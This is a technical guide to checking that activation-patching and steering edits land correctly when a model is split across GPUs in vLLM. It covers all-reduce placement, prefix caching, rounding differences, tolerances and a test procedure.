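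A researcher who wants to change a behaviour should therefore test edits at several kinds of place, including those where the lens shows little. These tests add very little time. Training the lenses for Llama 3 8B took about 20 hours on a four-GPU machine, while scoring 192 places and running 24 series of edits took less than ten minutes.

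## Checking that an edit reached the right component

When a steering vector is on the wrong GPU, PyTorch stops with an error. Other mistakes, such as using a neuron's number in the full MLP to index one GPU's slice, let the run finish with a believable answer. Researchers can find these mistakes by testing an edit in cases where they already know the right result.

### Adding before or after the all-reduce

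In the small network under tensor parallelism, GPU 0 contributes 5 and GPU 1 contributes 4, and the all-reduce gives both GPUs 9. Suppose a researcher wants to add 1.5 to this output to get 10.5. If a hook adds 1.5 on both GPUs before the all-reduce, the partial sums become 6.5 and 5.5, and the output is 12. With eight GPUs, the same hook would add eight times the intended amount.

If the hook runs after the all-reduce but only on GPU 0, GPU 0 has 10.5 and GPU 1 still has 9. Suppose the next layer has one hidden value on each GPU, each equal to the layer's input, and adds the two. The result should be 21, but the GPUs compute 10.5 + 9 = 19.5. Without the edit, the result would be 18, so the edit appears to have half its real effect. Both GPUs then add 19.5 to their own copies of the residual stream, so the copies still differ by 1.5 after that layer.

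Whether a misplaced hook gives a wrong answer also depends on the kind of edit:

| Edit | Correct output | Both GPUs, before the all-reduce | GPU 0 only, before the all-reduce | GPU 0 only, after the all-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1.5 | 10.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 10.5 and 9 |
| Replace with 7 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 7 and 9 |
| Double | 18 | 18 | 14 | 18 and 9 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 and 9 |

Zeroing a component's output on both GPUs before the all-reduce gives the right result, but adding a vector on both GPUs counts it twice, because the all-reduce sums their outputs. A researcher who tests a hook only with zero ablation could therefore miss this error.

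vLLM's developers guard against this mistake in their own code. If a row-cut layer would add a bias while its all-reduce is off, vLLM raises an error when it builds the layer. That check doesn't cover a vector added by a researcher's hook.

### The two halves of vLLM's residual stream

Because vLLM often stores the residual stream as two separate tensors, an edit that depends on the activation needs their sum.

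*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers Qwen3 models to shorten their reasoning by adding a vector whose length is a fixed multiple of the residual stream's length. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, and vLLM stores it as two tensors, (3, 0) and (0, 4), that sum to it. A hook that reads only the first tensor would calculate a length of 3, so it would steer in the right direction but at 60% of the intended strength. Vitenko's hook uses the sum, and in mixture-of-experts layers it runs after vLLM has combined the experts' outputs.

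### Cached keys and values

vLLM's prefix cache reuses stored keys and values when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. In the forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a user reports that a model kept repeating itself until they changed the system prompt slightly. The reply explains that later requests can reuse faulty cached values if they start with the same text. A reply in another thread, *Will using Prefix Cache cause LLM to generate repetitive responses?*, warns that the cache may confuse requests that have the same text but different images. A steering vector isn't part of the text either, so the cache can confuse steered and unsteered requests unless the plugin prevents it.

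If the steered request runs first, the unsteered comparison can inherit the edit through the cache. This can matter a great deal, since *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers models with a single change to the cache. If the unsteered request runs first, vLLM skips the cached tokens in the steered one, so the hook never runs on them.

vLLM caches tokens in full blocks, usually of 16. For a 100-token prompt it can reuse 96 tokens and process only the last four, so a patching map would show effects only at those four positions. That looks like a real finding, because the last token often matters most. A trial with a 15-token prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the prompt doesn't fill a block. Turning prefix caching off with `--no-enable-prefix-caching` avoids it.

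Even with prefix caching turned off, vLLM can rebuild a request's own cache. This can happen when vLLM runs short of memory, discards the cache and later recomputes it from the text. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) used hooks in vLLM to steer QwQ-32B as it solved block-stacking puzzles with disguised action names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, they warn that vLLM recomputes cached values without the steering.

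The main steering experiment edited only tokens 1,500 to 2,500 of texts that could reach 24,576 tokens, so a recomputation could remove the edit at any point in the long stretch that followed. The statistically significant gains in accuracy averaged only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. If a third of the runs lost the edit, a gain of 1.8 points could shrink to 1.2. Running fewer requests at once makes recomputation less likely.

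Kharlapenko and colleagues also saw numerical instability in long runs and dealt with it by repeating the experiment with different sets of disguised names. Averaging over many runs reduces random errors but doesn't restore steering that was lost.

### Why correct runs differ slightly

Even without a mistake, a split model rarely gives exactly the same numbers as an unsplit one. Computers round the results of additions, so the order matters. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If one GPU adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right and rounds after each step, it gets 256. If a second GPU adds the two ones first and sends over 2, the total is 258. Real GPU code usually keeps extra precision inside a matrix multiplication, which reduces these errors.

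In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trace the differences under tensor parallelism to the row-cut layers, where changing the number of GPUs changes the order in which sums are added. Column-cut layers and pipeline parallelism don't have this problem. They ran Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, with one, two, four and eight GPUs. The outputs differed across all four settings, and accuracy varied by over 4%, which is little more than one of the test's 30 problems.

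A tiny difference can grow during generation. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also make the router choose different experts. A test should therefore compare logits from a single pass over a fixed text, not generated answers.

Batch size can also change a model's outputs, because GPU code may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. In NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue*, the same samples received different probabilities in two stages of training that used different batch sizes. The mismatch disappeared when the developers made the sizes equal. The problem affected a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 but not Llama 3.1 8B.

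Higher precision removes most of these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the same contest, the distilled Qwen model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9% in BF16 and almost zero in 32-bit precision. To tell rounding from a misplaced edit, one can therefore repeat the comparison in 32 bits. The gap should nearly vanish if rounding caused it and remain if the edit was misplaced.

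One of NVIDIA's own results looks suspicious by this standard. A reward model, which scores answers during training, had these validation losses:

| GPUs sharing each layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.6035 | 0.6010 | 0.5864 | 0.6021 |

NVIDIA attributes the discrepancy to the order of the sums. But when the developers turned off mixed precision to run in full precision, each of the four losses stayed the same to four decimal places. Either the setting didn't change the precision or something other than rounding was wrong, particularly with four GPUs. A researcher who gets a result like this should look for a bug before accepting a larger tolerance.

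Some software removes the differences by fixing the order of addition. SGLang has a deterministic mode that makes results independent of batch size, but *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that it can reduce the throughput of Llama 3 models by up to 52%. Zhang and colleagues wrote GPU operations that also give identical results for different numbers of GPUs. For example, these operations always add four numbers as (a + b) + (c + d), whether one GPU holds all four or two GPUs hold two each. With them, any remaining difference between a split and an unsplit run of the same code points to a bug.

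NVIDIA instead recommends cutting the second matrix by columns as well, so the GPUs join finished slices rather than adding partial sums. This also prevents the double-adding mistake, although a hook may then receive only a slice.

### Choosing a tolerance

NVIDIA compares a training engine with an inference engine by averaging e^|difference in log-probability| over the tokens, and investigates when the average exceeds 1.05, which corresponds to probabilities about 5% apart. This threshold is reasonable for checking a whole engine but too coarse for detecting small patching effects.

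A better tolerance is based on the quantity the experiment measures. In the "Mary" and "John" example, the logit differences on the clean and corrupted prompts are 6.54 apart. Suppose the unedited model's logit difference on the same prompt varies by up to 0.03 with batch size and the number of GPUs. A patching effect compares two runs, so its error could reach 0.06, or about 0.01 on the normalised scale. Rounding could then explain a normalised effect of 0.01, but not one of 0.5.

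The tolerance also has to be smaller than the change a bug would cause. If an edit misses one of eight GPUs, its effect might fall by roughly an eighth. For an edit that should change the logit difference by 4, that shortfall is 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.06. But if the edit should change it by only 0.4, the shortfall is 0.05, and the test would not detect the bug. So it is best to test with a strong edit, even if the experiment will use a weak one.

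Experiments that sample text need a wider margin. In two of Vitenko's runs, the same unsteered model scored 90.2% and 91.4% on the same 400 questions. That 1.2-point difference is larger than the 0.82-point drop in accuracy that steering caused on another test. Vitenko therefore compares steered results only with a baseline from the same run.

### A test procedure

It is easiest to test an edit on a small model from the same family, using the same engine and number of GPUs as the real experiment. For example, Llama 3.1 8B can stand in for the 70B model. If a family has no small model, a researcher can load only the first few layers of the large one. Kimi K2 Thinking's layers take about 10 GB each, so four fit on an H100. The output will be nonsense, but the split and unsplit versions should still give the same output.

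1. **Patch a run with its own activations.** The output shouldn't change. This test can find slices joined in the wrong order, or a total written where a partial sum belongs. In the small network, storing 9 and writing it on both GPUs before the all-reduce gives 18. However, a hook that never runs also passes. vLLM-Lens can only add vectors, so there the test adds zero and shows nothing.
2. **Patch the whole residual stream.** Replace the corrupted prompt's residual stream after one layer, at every token, with the clean one. The next-token prediction depends only on these vectors from then on, so the effect should be 1. A smaller effect suggests that the hook didn't run or missed some tokens.
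3. **Compare with one GPU.** Make the same edit on the split and unsplit model, and compare how much it changes the logits in each. The raw logits may agree closely even when a weak edit has failed.
4. **Compare with changed weights.** Zero one neuron with a hook at every token. Then remove the hook, zero that neuron's weights in the MLP's second matrix before loading the model, and let the engine do the splitting. The outputs should match, as they do in the small network, where both methods give 7 for the third neuron. To test an added vector, use it as the second matrix's bias if the model's code allows one. The small network then gives the correct 10.5.
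5. **Check that the ranks agree.** After the edit, compare the copies of the residual stream on all the GPUs that share the layer.

For the last test, every rank can run this function:

```python
def largest_gap(x, group):
    low, high = x.clone(), x.clone()
    dist.all_reduce(low, op=dist.ReduceOp.MIN, group=group)
    dist.all_reduce(high, op=dist.ReduceOp.MAX, group=group)
    return (high - low).abs().max()
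```

The result should be zero or very close to it, but the one-GPU edit from earlier gives 1.5. vLLM-Lens records activations only on rank 0, so its recordings can't show whether another rank missed the edit. Matching values on both GPUs don't prove that the edit was applied correctly, because adding the vector twice gives 12 on both.

This check doesn't apply to slices, or to the residual stream under sequence parallelism. The method in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) first gathers the parts of the text from all the GPUs.

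Layer numbers are also worth checking. vLLM's example of its own system for saving hidden states specifies layer 36 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. If the count started from zero, the last layer would be 35, so 36 presumably means the residual stream after all 36 layers. A researcher can save activations from the same prompt with vLLM's system and with a plugin, then compare them to see which layer numbers correspond.

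For edits made during text generation, the hook can also log which tokens it edited. Vitenko's method steers only at the ends of paragraphs in the model's reasoning, and Vitenko checked that the edits were applied there.

For a trained edit, the gradient on the split model should also match the gradient on one GPU. In the earlier example, which adds a trainable number α to all four hidden values, the correct gradient for α is 4.5. If the two GPUs have 3 and 1.5, the script hasn't combined their gradients. If both have 2.25, it has averaged the gradients instead of adding them. If both have 9, it has added two gradients that were already complete.

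The training loss may not reveal these last two errors. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so halving or doubling every gradient hardly changes the updates.
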